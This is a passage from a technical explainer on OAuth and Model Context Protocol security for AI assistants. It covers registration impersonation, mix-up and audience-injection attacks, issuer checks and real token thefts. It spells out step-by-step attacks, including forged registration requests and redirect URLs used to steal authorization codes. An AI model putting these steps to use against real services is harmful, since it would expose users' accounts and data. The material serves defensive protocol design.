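The assistant then starts the code flow with `s6BhdRkqt3` as its identifier.

A server can restrict registration by requiring an *initial access token*, which a developer typically gets by signing up on the service's website. This brings back the manual step that dynamic registration was meant to remove. Richer and colleagues recommend that servers accept requests without such a token, so that any client can register.

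### A trusted name with an attacker's callback

With open registration, nobody checks that the party registering "Day Assistant" has anything to do with the assistant. An attacker can send the same request with his own callback:

```
{
  "client_name": "Day Assistant",
  "logo_uri": "https://attacker.example/logo.png",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://attacker.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
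}
```

The rest of the attack uses the ordinary flow:

1. The server gives the attacker a valid `client_id`.
2. He creates a PKCE verifier and builds a link to login.example with his identifier, callback address and code challenge.
3. The user opens the link, logs in at the real service and sees a request from "Day Assistant". She approves it.
4. The server compares the redirect URI with the registered one. They match, so it sends the code to attacker.example.
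5. The attacker redeems the code with his verifier and receives a token for her calendar.

Exact matching and PKCE both work correctly here and neither helps, because the attacker supplied the values that the server checks.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack on a server that gives AI coding tools access to an application's error reports. The server's public metadata file listed an open registration address, which accepted any callback. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-26390 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed the same weakness in 114 of the 119 servers they tested.

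RFC 7591 had warned in 2015 that a rogue client might use a legitimate client's name and logo, and it told servers to treat unsigned details as the client's own claims. It suggested warning users when the logo and the callback are on different domains, or when a client has registered only recently. An attacker can easily defeat the first check by copying the logo to his own site, as in the request above. The second would produce a warning for nearly every MCP client, because new registrations are normal in MCP.

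Some servers don't check whether the client has registered. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the `client_id` in authorization requests with an invented one, some servers continued anyway. Such a server has no registered callback to compare with the one in the request. An attacker can also put a familiar application's identifier in a link, and the approval page may then show that application's details. The danger is greater if an MCP server uses one shared `client_id` at another service for all its clients, since that service can't tell them apart.

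### Signed registration in open banking

Dynamic registration doesn't have to be open to everyone. RFC 7591 also defines the *software statement*, a signed file in which an issuer vouches for a client's details. If the authorization server trusts the issuer, the signed values override any conflicting values in the registration request.

Britain's open banking system uses this mechanism. It lets customers share their bank data with other firms, such as budgeting apps. A firm must first get authorization from the financial regulator and enrol in a central directory. The directory issues a signed software statement that names the firm's software and lists its permitted redirect URIs. When the firm registers with a bank, the bank verifies the directory's signature and rejects any redirect URI that isn't on the list. The firm must also connect using a certificate that identifies it.

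The certificate matters because a software statement alone doesn't identify whoever presents it. Developers typically ship the same statement with every copy of a program, so an attacker can extract it, but can't add a callback of their own without invalidating the signature.

An attacker who wanted to register "Day Assistant" with a British bank would therefore need a regulated firm's credentials or their own directory entry. Registration is still automatic, so a firm can connect to many banks without filling in a form at each. But the system relies on a regulator that decides which firms may take part and a directory that every bank trusts, and MCP has no equivalent of either.

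### Client ID metadata documents

A client ID metadata document replaces the registration request with a file on the client's own website, and the file's address serves as the `client_id`. Parecki (2025) reports in *Client ID Metadata Document Adopted by the OAuth Working Group* that sites using IndieAuth, a login protocol, had identified clients by web address for over a decade when the IETF's OAuth working group took up the idea. The social network Bluesky had also implemented it.

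The assistant's maker could publish this file at `https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json`:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Day Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported": ["private_key_jwt"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://assistant.example/keys.json"
}
```

The current draft, Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, sets out what happens next:

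1. The assistant checks that login.example supports these documents, then sends the user's browser there with the file's address as the `client_id`.
2. The authorization server fetches the file over an encrypted connection.
3. It checks that the `client_id` inside the file is identical to the address it fetched.
4. It checks that the redirect URI in the request is on the file's list.
5. It shows the approval page, and the code flow continues as usual.

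The comparison in the third step is literal, so `https://example.com/client` and `https://example.com:443/client` count as different clients even though they point to the same location. The server must not follow redirects when it fetches the file. Otherwise, an attacker could use an open redirector on assistant.example to make the server load the attacker's file under the assistant's address.

Anyone can read the file, so it can't contain a client secret. A client that can protect a private key publishes the matching public key, here at `keys.json`, and signs its token requests with the private key.

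The documents also remove several practical problems that Model Context Protocol's blog described in August 2025. Under dynamic registration, each installation of an assistant usually gets its own identifier, so an administrator may see thousands of records for one application. Anyone can fill the server's database by sending more registration requests. If the server deletes an old record, it no longer has a trusted callback for that `client_id`, so the client may never receive an error saying that its registration is gone. With a metadata document, every copy of the assistant uses the same address, and the server needs to store only a temporary copy of the file.

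#### What control of an address proves

If the attacker puts the assistant's address in his link, the server fetches the assistant's real file, finds that attacker.example is not on the file's list and refuses the request. He can publish his own file with the same name and logo, but its address will be on a domain he controls.

The server can therefore verify that whoever controls a web address has approved a callback, but not how the client will behave. An attacker can buy a domain that looks like the assistant's and publish an accurate file for a malicious program. Parecki and Smith suggest extra warnings for recently registered domains or for the first 100 users of a client. A server can also keep a list of trusted domains.

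Even control of the address may not be secure. A site that lets users upload files may host an attacker's document under its own name. A site that builds the document from parts of the requested address could let an attacker insert a callback. Parecki and Smith therefore forbid clients from using untrusted input to build the document. If the assistant's maker lets its domain expire, the next owner can take over the client's identity, including any trust servers have placed in it.

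For clients that run on websites, the document's security advantage over dynamic registration is smaller than it first appears, because a server that uses dynamic registration can also inspect the callback's domain. The Model Context Protocol blog notes that domain restrictions and warnings work with both methods. The document also adds an identifier that stays the same across servers and installations, which makes a list of trusted clients much easier to maintain.

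#### Fetching addresses that an attacker chose

With metadata documents, an authorization server has to fetch a URL supplied by an unknown client. An attacker can use this for *server-side request forgery*, making the server send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly. For example, the `client_id` could be the address of an administration page that only machines inside the company can reach.

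Parecki and Smith prohibit fetching from private and other special-purpose network addresses. The server has to check the IP address a domain name resolves to, because an attacker can point a public name at a private machine. They also recommend reading no more than 5 kilobytes. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), the proposal that brought the method into MCP, advises servers to fetch the file only after the user has logged in and to limit how often they do so.

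An attacker could also ask many authorization servers to fetch from one victim's site. Carleton and Parecki consider this attack unattractive because each request uses about as much of the attacker's traffic as it sends to the victim, and servers can reuse a file they have already fetched.

A client could change its logo after a review, or show the reviewer a different image from the one users see. The server must therefore download the logo and serve its own copy.

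### Local programs and the approval page

Metadata documents don't stop the local impostor described earlier, a program on the user's computer that starts its own flow under an agent's public identifier. The impostor can give the address of the real agent's metadata document as its `client_id` and listen on the same local port. The server then fetches the real document and finds the `localhost` callback listed there.

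Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that this risk is the same as under dynamic registration. A list of trusted domains doesn't prevent the impersonation, because the impostor uses a trusted domain's document. The sample document in the current Model Context Protocol specification describes a client exposed to this risk, with two local callbacks and no key.

The approval page can show three pieces of information about the client, and an attacker has a different degree of control over each:

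| Shown to the user | What an attacker can make it show |
|---|---|
| Name and logo | Whatever he likes, unless the server reviews them |
| Hostname of the `client_id` document | A site where he can publish a file, or the site of a client that uses local callbacks |
| Hostname of the redirect URI | A site or computer where he can receive the code |

The hostname of the redirect URI is the most important of these because the code goes there. In the dynamic registration attack, a hostname such as "attacker.example" may be the only sign of the attacker on the approval page. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that more than half the servers they tested didn't display the redirect address.

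MCP requires servers to show the hostname of the callback URL, while the draft by Parecki and Smith recommends showing the hostname of the `client_id`. Servers should show both, because the draft allows a document on one domain to list callbacks on another. It allows this partly for compatibility with an older system, but servers may still require the two domains to match.

Showing the address only helps users who read it and know what it should be, and it can't expose a local impostor. To identify the program itself, the server needs evidence that an impostor cannot copy. Model Context Protocol's blog proposes that the assistant's maker keep a signing key on its own servers. The user logs in to the assistant, the maker's server issues a short-lived signed statement, and the assistant presents it to the authorization server. A malicious program would then also have to get through the maker's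 login. Carleton and Parecki warn that it might still succeed by relaying requests to the maker's signing service.

Phones offer a stronger check, because iOS and Android can attest that an app is genuine before the maker's server signs anything. According to slides for an IETF meeting, this makes impersonating such apps "unreasonably expensive". Desktop and command-line agents, which often use local callbacks, have no equally general attestation service. MCP allows authorization servers to require this kind of evidence but doesn't make it mandatory.

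### From recommendation to deprecation

MCP's first authorization framework, from March 2025, strongly recommended dynamic registration to spare users from registering clients manually. It also allowed servers to set their own registration policies, but didn't specify what a safe policy would be.

Kenton Varda, an engineer at Cloudflare, writes that "practically nobody" implemented RFC 7591 before MCP, but he thinks it "may actually be the most important unlock in the whole spec" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

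The June 2025 revision kept the recommendation. Carleton and Parecki submitted their proposal in July, and the November revision adopted it. Clients and authorization servers "should" now support metadata documents and "may" support dynamic registration. Model Context Protocol deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026 but left it available for servers that don't support metadata documents. According to the protocol's list of deprecated features, the first version that can remove it is the first released on or after 28 July 2027.

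The same July revision also fixed part of the method it was deprecating. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that when clients register, they must now state whether they are web or native applications, so that servers can apply the right callback rules. Without this field, servers that follow OpenID Connect's rules treat a desktop agent as a website and may reject its `localhost` address.

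Clients should now try four methods in order: an existing registration, a metadata document, dynamic registration, and finally asking the user for an identifier. An attacker can ignore this order. If a server accepts metadata documents but leaves dynamic registration open, he can still use it to register "Day Assistant" with his own callback. The server has to close dynamic registration or restrict the callbacks it accepts, and closing it cuts off any client that hasn't adopted metadata documents.

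The new method isn't finished either. MCP's rules still refer to the working group's first draft, but Parecki and Smith published the fourth in November 2026. In it, they discourage the use of a field that MCP's sample document includes to state how a client authenticates.

### Who would run the gate

The argument for open registration is that users should be free to choose their assistant. If the calendar company approves clients one by one, it can exclude an assistant that competes with its own, and a new developer may wait months for a decision. Open registration avoids these problems, but an attacker whose client is blocked can register another within seconds, and requiring a metadata document raises the attacker's cost only to the price of a domain name.

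Carleton and Parecki let each server set its own rules for accepting clients. An open server can accept any client with a valid document, while a protected one can accept only clients from domains it trusts. They observe that MCP has far more servers than clients, so a list of the common clients could be short. Such lists are easy to justify for services that move money or hold medical records, because one mistaken approval can do serious harm. But the lists also favour established assistants, since the operator of a small server has little reason to investigate an unfamiliar one.

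A shared authority could check clients so that each server doesn't have to, as the directory does in open banking. Among the alternatives to manual registration, Richer and Parecki list OpenID Federation, in which clients register through an authority that many services recognise. But somebody would have to fund that authority, set its admission rules and hear appeals from rejected developers. Carleton and Parecki rejected client certificates for MCP because an open system has no certificate authority that all the servers would trust.

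In a company, an administrator can make these decisions for the staff by approving the assistant's document address once in the company's login system and refusing all other clients. Parecki and Smith expect this arrangement to be common in large organisations. Someone using an assistant privately has no administrator, so she depends on the calendar company's policy and the information on its approval page.

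## Clients that deal with many authorization servers

A client that uses several authorization servers has to know which one issued the authorization code that a browser brings back. OAuth 2.0 provided no reliable way to find out.

According to *OAuth 2.0 Security Reinforced* (Lodderstedt and Fett, 2019), OAuth's original designers expected each client to use one trustworthy provider, configured in advance. Such a client can safely send every authorization code to the same place, so the designers had little reason to add protection against a malicious server. Later clients worked with several providers, and some could connect to any server a user named. If one of those servers is malicious, it can try to obtain codes that an honest server issued.

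### A formal model of OAuth

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz found four attacks on OAuth 2.0 while trying to prove it secure (*A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, 2016). They modelled the standard with the recommended security measures in place to avoid rediscovering known attacks.

In their model, browsers, web servers and attackers exchange messages, and any waiting message may arrive next. The model treats cryptography as perfect and describes it with equations, such as this one for public-key encryption:

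dec(enc(x, pub(k)), k) = x

Only someone who holds the private key k can recover x from the encrypted message. The attacker records every message he receives and can send anything he can derive from them under these rules. A proof in the model therefore covers every attack the model can express, including ones nobody has thought of. A *web attacker* can send and receive only at his own network addresses, while a *network attacker* can also intercept and forge other people's traffic.

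The model includes browser windows, scripts, cookies, redirects and several message headers. This detail mattered, because some of the attacks depend on how browsers behave:

- After a login, some servers may redirect the browser with status code 307, which makes it send the login form again to the new address. A malicious client then receives the user's password. OAuth 2.0 had called the choice of redirect "an implementation detail".
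- In the mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server obtains a code that an honest one issued.
- The `state` value can leak through the `Referer` header. Unlike a code, it was not limited to a single use, so an attacker could still use it to forge a callback.
- Some clients use a different callback address for each authorization server and rely on the address alone to tell them apart. A malicious server can send the browser to the honest server's callback with a code for the attacker's own account.

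The researchers confirmed all four attacks on real software. The mix-up attack worked on two open-source implementations, `mod_auth_openidc` and `pyoidc`, and the callback attack worked on the New York Times website.

With repairs for all four in place, Fett and colleagues proved three properties. The first two are that an attacker can't obtain data that a user has made available to an honest client, and can't log in to an honest client as that user. Neither holds if the attacker controls the authorization server, the user's browser or a client to which the user gave their password. The third, session integrity, means that a client gains access only after the user has started a flow, and that an honest server completes the flow for the account the user chose.

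The first two properties hold even against a network attacker. Session integrity holds only against web attackers, because a general weakness of web sessions lets a network attacker plant cookies in a user's browser and log the user in to the attacker's account.

The theorem applies to any number of clients, servers and browsers, but only if honest sites load no untrusted scripts and have no open redirectors. The model omits scopes, refresh tokens and revocation, so the proof does not establish whether an agent's access is suitably narrow or whether a user can withdraw it.

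### The mix-up attack

In the calendar example, H is the honest authorization server at login.example, and A is a malicious one at attacker.example. The assistant uses the same callback page for both and stores the user's choice of server in her browser session.

1. The user asks the assistant to connect a service that relies on A.

2. The assistant records A in her session and sends her browser there:

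```
https://attacker.example/authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=assistant-at-a
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
  &state=n7Qd2xLw
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

3. Instead of showing a login page, A redirects the browser to H. It replaces the client identifier with the one the assistant uses at H, which is public, and keeps the `state` value and code challenge:

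```
https://login.example/authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=day-assistant
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
  &state=n7Qd2xLw
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &scope=calendar.read
```

4. H receives a valid request from a registered client with the correct callback. It asks the user to approve, or skips the question if she has approved the assistant before.

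5. H sends her browser back to the assistant with a code for her calendar:

```
https://assistant.example/callback?code=Xk29sVfQ&state=n7Qd2xLw
```

6. The assistant finds that the `state` value is correct and that her session names A. It therefore sends H's code, together with the code verifier, to A's token endpoint.

If the assistant is a public client, A can now redeem the code at H. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because A copied the challenge into the request to H and then received the matching verifier from the assistant.

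To redeem a code at H, a confidential client also needs its secret for H, which it hasn't sent to A. The attacker can get around this with code injection, as in the attacks on loose redirect matching. A puts the challenge from the attacker's own session into the victim's request, and the attacker then submits the victim's code in that session. The assistant redeems the code and connects her calendar to his account.

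In this version, the user tries to connect one service but lands on another's approval page, which she might notice. Fett and colleagues also describe a version in which she sees the page she expects. The user chooses H, but a network attacker, such as someone on the same wifi network, changes her choice to A in her first message to the client. The attacker then changes the client's reply so that her browser still goes to H, although the client has recorded A. This works only if the first exchange is unencrypted, as it often was in 2016, when browsers tried an unencrypted connection first for typed addresses.

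### The issuer value

The attack succeeds because the reply in step 5 doesn't identify the server that sent it. Fett and colleagues proposed that each server add its identity to the reply, and proved that this was enough to stop the attack in their model. The IETF standardised the idea in March 2022 as RFC 9207. With the `iss` value, short for "issuer", H's reply becomes:

```
https://assistant.example/callback?code=Xk29sVfQ
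  &state=n7Qd2xLw
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example
```

The assistant compares this issuer with the one it recorded in step 2, `https://attacker.example`. The two differ, so it stops without sending the code. A can't alter the issuer in H's reply, because the reply travels through the user's browser to the assistant over encrypted connections.

A could instead give a false issuer in its metadata file, where authorization servers publish their issuer and other addresses. If the file listed `https://login.example` as A's issuer, the comparison would succeed. To prevent this, the client must check that the issuer in the file matches the address it used to locate the file. Model Context Protocol warns that the `iss` check "provides no protection" if the client took the expected issuer from an unvalidated source.

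A client can also use a separate callback address for each server. H would then return the browser to H's callback, and the assistant would detect that this doesn't match A, the server recorded in the session. The client has to compare the callback address with the session, because relying on the address alone allows the fourth attack from the 2016 analysis.

### Audience injection

The issuer check protects the code but not the credential a client uses to identify itself. In 2025, Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele described how a malicious server can obtain that credential and use it at an honest server. According to IETF meeting minutes (2025), the flaw was discovered during an analysis of OpenID Federation, a system in which clients register through a shared authority.

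The attack concerns clients that sign a short statement with a private key instead of sending a secret. The statement names an audience, the server that should accept it. Several standards allowed or encouraged clients to use the server's token endpoint as the audience, even for statements they sent to another of its addresses. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026), in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, explain how A exploits this by listing H's token endpoint as its own:

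```
"issuer": "https://attacker.example",
"token_endpoint": "https://login.example/token"
```

The client must have the same identifier at both servers and use the same key for both. The attack then takes three steps:

1. The client contacts A at an address other than the token endpoint, such as the one for revoking tokens.
2. It signs a statement with `https://login.example/token` as the audience and sends it to A.
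3. A presents the statement to H, which accepts it as proof that A is the client.

The first step needs a different address because the client would send an ordinary token request straight to H, so A would never receive the statement.

A can then obtain tokens in the client's name, including for users who believe they are approving the honest client. Binding tokens to a key doesn't prevent this, because A impersonates the client from the start and can have H bind the token to A's key. The 2016 theorem did not rule out this attack because clients in its model had either a shared secret or no credential.

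Würtele and colleagues recommend that the client use the server's validated issuer as the only audience. The statement the client sends to A would then name `https://attacker.example`, and H would refuse it. The client can instead name the exact address to which it is sending the statement. Some servers accept only their token endpoint as the audience. For those, the draft suggests using a separate key for each server or, failing that, a different client identifier for each.

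Client ID metadata documents make the attack's conditions easier to meet. A client with such a document has the same identifier at every authorization server by design, and the document lists the same public keys for all of them. Adding more keys wouldn't separate the servers, because H would accept a signature from any key listed. The fallback measures therefore don't suit such a client, so it needs to set the audience correctly. The attack still requires the client to sign in at one of A's other addresses, which many clients may never do.

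The IETF is also revising RFC 7523, the standard for these signed statements. IETF's *WG Last Call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 December 2025 for the working group's final comments on the revision.

### Platforms with many tools

An *integration platform* connects a user's accounts at different services so that, for example, a new email can create a task in another program. Outside developers can often add their own apps, including the settings that determine where the platform sends users for approval. An attacker can therefore introduce a malicious authorization server by publishing an app.

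Luo and colleagues described two attacks on such platforms at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. In *cross-app OAuth account takeover*, the victim connects the attacker's app, which redirects her browser to the authorization server of an honest app, as in the mix-up attack. The platform then sends the authorization code to the attacker. He injects it into his own session, which lets his account on the platform operate her account at the honest app. *Cross-app OAuth request forgery* connects the attacker's account at the honest app to the victim's account on the platform. It affects platforms that identify the app only by the callback address.

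In *Back to the Future*, their slides for a Black Hat talk the same month, Luo, Wang and colleagues recall that in 2024 they found 24 major platforms vulnerable to attacks of this general kind. These included smart-home systems, voice assistants, workflow tools and services that let language models use plugins.

#### When the issuer check is not enough

The `iss` value may not protect these platforms. Suppose a platform asks app developers to enter each of the authorization server's addresses separately. An attacker can enter the honest server's issuer, `https://login.example`, but give his own address as the token endpoint. The platform receives a genuine reply from the honest server, finds that the issuer matches and sends the code to the attacker. Two apps can also legitimately share an authorization server, and therefore an issuer. *Updating the Security BCP* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues)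 gives the example of two Dropbox integrations.

For this reason, Luo objected when the OAuth working group discussed mix-up protection for OAuth 2.1 in March 2026. According to IETF's *OAuth WG Meeting Minutes* (2026), he argued that requiring the issuer in the response was not enough on its own.

The draft by Würtele and colleagues instead has the platform give each tool configuration its own identifier. The platform puts this identifier in the callback address and also stores it in the user's session. When the browser returns, it compares the two and stops if they differ. The draft still accepts the issuer check for platforms that meet these conditions:

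- The platform has dropped the implicit flow.
- The tool's settings contain an issuer instead of separately entered addresses.
- The platform looks up the server's addresses from that issuer while the flow is running.
- The authorization server returns `iss`, or the callback address contains the issuer.

Under these rules, the attacker can no longer combine H's issuer with his own token endpoint.

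#### Token managers for agents

The Black Hat talk applied this research to platforms on which outside developers build agents. These platforms often run a *token manager*, which obtains and stores tokens so that developers don't have to. When a user wants to connect her calendar, the agent asks the manager to create a "connection", a record that identifies the tool, the agent and the user. The manager returns a link to the approval page. After she approves, the manager attaches the token to the connection. The agent can then send the manager the connection's identifier, and the manager either supplies the token or calls the tool itself.

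This arrangement divides an OAuth client's work between two programs. OAuth's standards don't specify how the programs should coordinate, so vendors have designed their own methods. According to Luo and colleagues, if the manager confuses any of the three parts of a connection, a malicious tool can attack another tool, a malicious agent can attack another agent, or one user of an agent can attack another.

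The attack between users closely resembles the 2009 attack on OAuth 1.0. The victim approves a link from a flow the attacker started, and the manager gives the attacker's connection access to the victim's calendar. The manager may run on a different site from the agent, in which case it can't read the session that shows who is logged in.

PKCE can't detect this, because the victim's browser carries out both the request and the return. Würtele and colleagues require the client to confirm that the user who finishes a flow is the one who started it. For example, the client can send the user's browser back to the agent's own site for this check before exchanging the code.

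#### The draft update to RFC 9700

The attacks became known too late to be included in RFC 9700, the best-practice document of January 2025. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025) issued the first working-group version of the update under the same title on 1 December 2025. It covered audience injection, the cross-tool attack and the attack between users, and described the cross-tool attack as a problem for clients whose callback addresses did not distinguish every tool. The July 2026 version corrects this by adding that separate addresses don't help if the client doesn't compare them with the session. It also covers a fourth attack, on intermediaries that share one registration among many clients.

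The July version is the third revision. The working group had it on the agenda for its meeting that month, according to the IETF (2026), but has not yet published it as a standard. It expires on 7 January 2027 unless the editors renew it. For now, a developer who follows only RFC 9700 gets the older advice on mix-up attacks and no advice on audience injection.

### How an MCP client finds its authorization server

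Early versions of MCP let a client fall back on default addresses, such as `/authorize` and `/token`. According to Descope, the June 2025 revision removed these and required clients to use protected resource metadata, a format the IETF defines in RFC 9728.

Suppose the user adds a recipe service to her assistant, and the service's MCP server is malicious. The assistant sends its first request without a token and receives this reply:

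```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata=
  "https://recipes.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The assistant fetches the file at that address:

```
{
  "resource": "https://recipes.example",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://attacker.example"]
}
```

The assistant then fetches the metadata of attacker.example and sends the user there to approve access. The malicious recipe service has chosen this authorization server, and the assistant's maker may never have heard of the service or the server.

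In 2016, Fett and colleagues had to argue that a client could plausibly use a malicious authorization server. With MCP, a user can cause this by adding one malicious MCP server. If she has already connected her calendar to the assistant, the attacker can also target the calendar's honest authorization server, which may skip the approval page because she has approved the assistant before.

Metadata documents also make the attack easier, because the assistant has the same `client_id` and callback at A and H. A can forward the assistant's request to H after changing only the scope and the `resource` value, which it sets to calendar.example. The resulting token is issued for the calendar, so it will pass the calendar's audience check.

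MCP's discovery method prevents the attack that relies on separately entered addresses, because the client gets the token endpoint from the issuer's own metadata file. A malicious MCP server can name H as its authorization server, but it can't change the addresses in H's file.

MCP relies on the issuer check because the other defence, a separate callback for each authorization server, doesn't fit its preferred registration method. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), the proposal behind the July rules, explains that this method uses a metadata document, a fixed file that can't list a callback for every server a client may meet. Dynamic registration could provide separate callbacks, but Lauber considered it too cumbersome to depend on for security.

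### MCP's rules for the issuer value

Before redirecting the browser, an MCP client must record the issuer from the server's validated metadata, alongside the code verifier. When the browser returns, the client follows one of four rules. The choice depends on whether the reply contains `iss` and whether the server's metadata advertises it, through a field called `authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported`:

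| Metadata advertises `iss` | Reply contains `iss` | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the reply |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceed |

The comparison is literal, so `https://login.example` and `https://login.example/` don't match. If the comparison fails, the client must abandon the flow. The check also applies to error responses, and after a mismatch the client must not show the user the error text.

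The third rule departs from RFC 9207, which recommends discarding a reply that contains `iss` if the server hasn't advertised support for it. Lauber argues that servers often start sending the value before they update their metadata, and that rejecting those replies would break legitimate connections. Comparing the value is just as safe here, because a reply from the wrong server still fails the comparison.

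The fourth rule leaves the mix-up attack possible. During the attack, the assistant believes it is dealing with A, so it consults A's metadata, and A can simply leave the field out. Everything then depends on H's reply:

- If H sends `iss`, the third rule applies. The value doesn't match A's issuer, and the assistant stops.
- If H doesn't send `iss`, the fourth rule applies. The assistant proceeds and sends H's code to A.

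The second rule doesn't close this gap, because it applies only if A chooses to advertise `iss`. An honest server therefore has to send `iss` to protect its users, but MCP only recommends this ("should") and doesn't require it. The assistant could protect users by rejecting every reply without `iss`, but it then couldn't connect to honest servers that don't send it.

MCP's development kits check `iss` in a shared library, but the application around them often handles the browser's return, so it also has to pass the value on. Lauber notes that an application that hasn't been updated may pass the code to the library without `iss`. If the server advertises `iss`, the library rejects the reply and the developer discovers the problem. But in a mix-up attack A doesn't advertise it, so the library would apply the fourth rule even though H sent the value correctly.

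The July rule on separate credentials, which the Agentic AI Foundation also describes, matters here too. If a client reused H's secret at A, the attacker would have what he needs to redeem a stolen code directly.

MCP's maintainers expect a later revision to require authorization servers to send `iss`. If it does, the revision will also have to specify when clients should start rejecting replies without it, because a client that still accepts such replies to support older servers will also accept them during an attack.

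## Stolen bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

Redirect checks, PKCE and the issuer value protect an authorization code until the right client has exchanged it. The client then holds an access token, and in most OAuth systems anyone who copies that token can use it. OAuth 1.0 gave tokens more protection because its clients normally signed each request with secrets that the request didn't contain.

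### A signed request and a bearer request

Under OAuth 1.0, the assistant would ask for next week's events like this:

```
GET /events?week=next HTTP/1.1
Host: calendar.example
Authorization: OAuth oauth_consumer_key="day-assistant",
  oauth_token="q8Zr41mTYd",
  oauth_signature_method="HMAC-SHA1",
  oauth_timestamp="1780000000",
  oauth_nonce="chapoH",
  oauth_signature="(the computed signature)"
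```

The same request with an OAuth 2.0 bearer token is much shorter:

```
GET /events?week=next HTTP/1.1
Host: calendar.example
Authorization: Bearer q8Zr41mTYd
```

Someone who finds the second request in a log can read the calendar until the token expires. Someone who finds the first has the token but can't sign a new request, because that takes two secrets. One belongs to the assistant, and the other came with the token:

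key = client_secret + "&" + token_secret

oauth_signature = BASE64(HMAC-SHA1(key, base_string))

HMAC-SHA1 combines a key with a text in such a way that only someone who knows the key can produce the result. The base string is a standard rendering of the request (line breaks added):

```
GET&https%3A%2F%2Fcalendar.example%2Fevents
&oauth_consumer_key%3Dday-assistant%26oauth_nonce%3DchapoH
%26oauth_signature_method%3DHMAC-SHA1%26oauth_timestamp%3D1780000000
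%26oauth_token%3Dq8Zr41mTYd%26week%3Dnext
```

The calendar's server builds the same string, computes the signature and compares it with the one it received. It also refuses any combination of token, timestamp and nonce (a random value) that it has seen before, so a thief can't simply resend the request.

Building that string was the hard part. Under the rules that Hammer-Lahav documented, the client collects parameters from the address, the header and sometimes the body. It decodes them, encodes them again differently, sorts them by name and then by value, joins them and encodes the result once more. A space that a web form sent as `+` must become `%20` before the last step. The literal text `%3D` in a parameter ends up as `%25253D`. If the client's string differs from the server's by a single character, the signatures don't match, and the developer can't tell from the mismatch which rule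 was misapplied.

The signature didn't cover most headers either, or the body in most requests. OAuth 1.0 also had a PLAINTEXT method, in which the client sent both secrets with the request and relied on encryption to hide them.

OAuth 2.0 relies on encryption throughout, and Jones and Hardt's bearer token standard requires TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses. Yaron Goland, then at Microsoft, defended this choice in *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, arguing that further protection would mean rebuilding something like TLS elsewhere in the software. He thought the complexity of TLS showed how hard this would be to get right, and he hadn't seen a use case that justified the effort.

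Hammer-Lahav gave a use case for signed requests in a mailing list thread, *What's the use case for signing OAuth 2.0 requests?* (2010). A client that discovers new servers while running has to know which of them can safely receive its token. It could ask about each new address, which he considered very inefficient, or follow a policy about where to send tokens, as browsers do with cookies, which he thought was "guaranteed to fail". If the client signs its requests instead, a malicious server that receives one can't use it anywhere else. In another thread, *Basic signature support in the core specification*, he told the working group that it was "doing pretty badly on security". When he resigned as editor in 2012, he called the new tokens "inherently less secure as specified", in a post quoted in Carvalho's *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell* (2012).

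His use case is now normal for an MCP client, and under MCP's audience rule a malicious server should receive only a token that other servers refuse. But both men were arguing mainly about tokens in transit, and in the largest known thefts, attackers took tokens from where they were stored or displayed. Signatures would have helped less against these thefts, because an OAuth 1.0 client had to store the token's secret as well as the token, and a thief who copied its database could get both.

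### Four thefts

In September 2018, attackers stole access tokens for about 30 million Facebook accounts by exploiting "View As", a feature that showed users how their profile looked to someone else. According to Facebook, three bugs combined to make a video uploader on that page create a token for the other person, with the permissions of Facebook's mobile app. The attackers copied the token from the page and repeated the process with that person's friends, starting from about 400,000 accounts.

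The attackers collected contact details for 29 million people. For 14 million of them, they also collected data such as recent searches and places visited. They could do this because the mobile app had broad permissions. Facebook fixed the vulnerability two days after it recognised the attack and reset the tokens of 90 million accounts, 40 million of them as a precaution.

In April 2022, GitHub noticed somebody downloading private code with tokens it had issued to Heroku and Travis CI, companies that host and test software. Heroku later reported that an attacker had used a compromised machine account's token to enter one of its databases and copy the GitHub tokens stored there for its customers. Travis CI traced its part of the incident to a key that connected its service to Heroku.

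The attacker downloaded data from dozens of organisations. One was npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages. GitHub believed he found a cloud storage key in npm's private code. He used it to reach an old backup with the login details of about 100,000 users. GitHub's tokens for such apps had no fixed expiry date, so they would have worked until somebody revoked them. The attacker listed the organisations he could reach but copied from only some of them, which limited the damage.

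Drift, an AI chat product owned by Salesloft, connects to Salesforce, where businesses keep their customer records. Salesloft reported that intruders had been in its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had granted to Drift. Between 8 and 18 August, they exported customers' Salesforce data. Google's threat researchers counted more than 700 affected organisations.

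The intruders searched the exports for more credentials, which people had often pasted into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen records. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. The intruders also targeted the login company Okta, but its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, so the stolen token failed.

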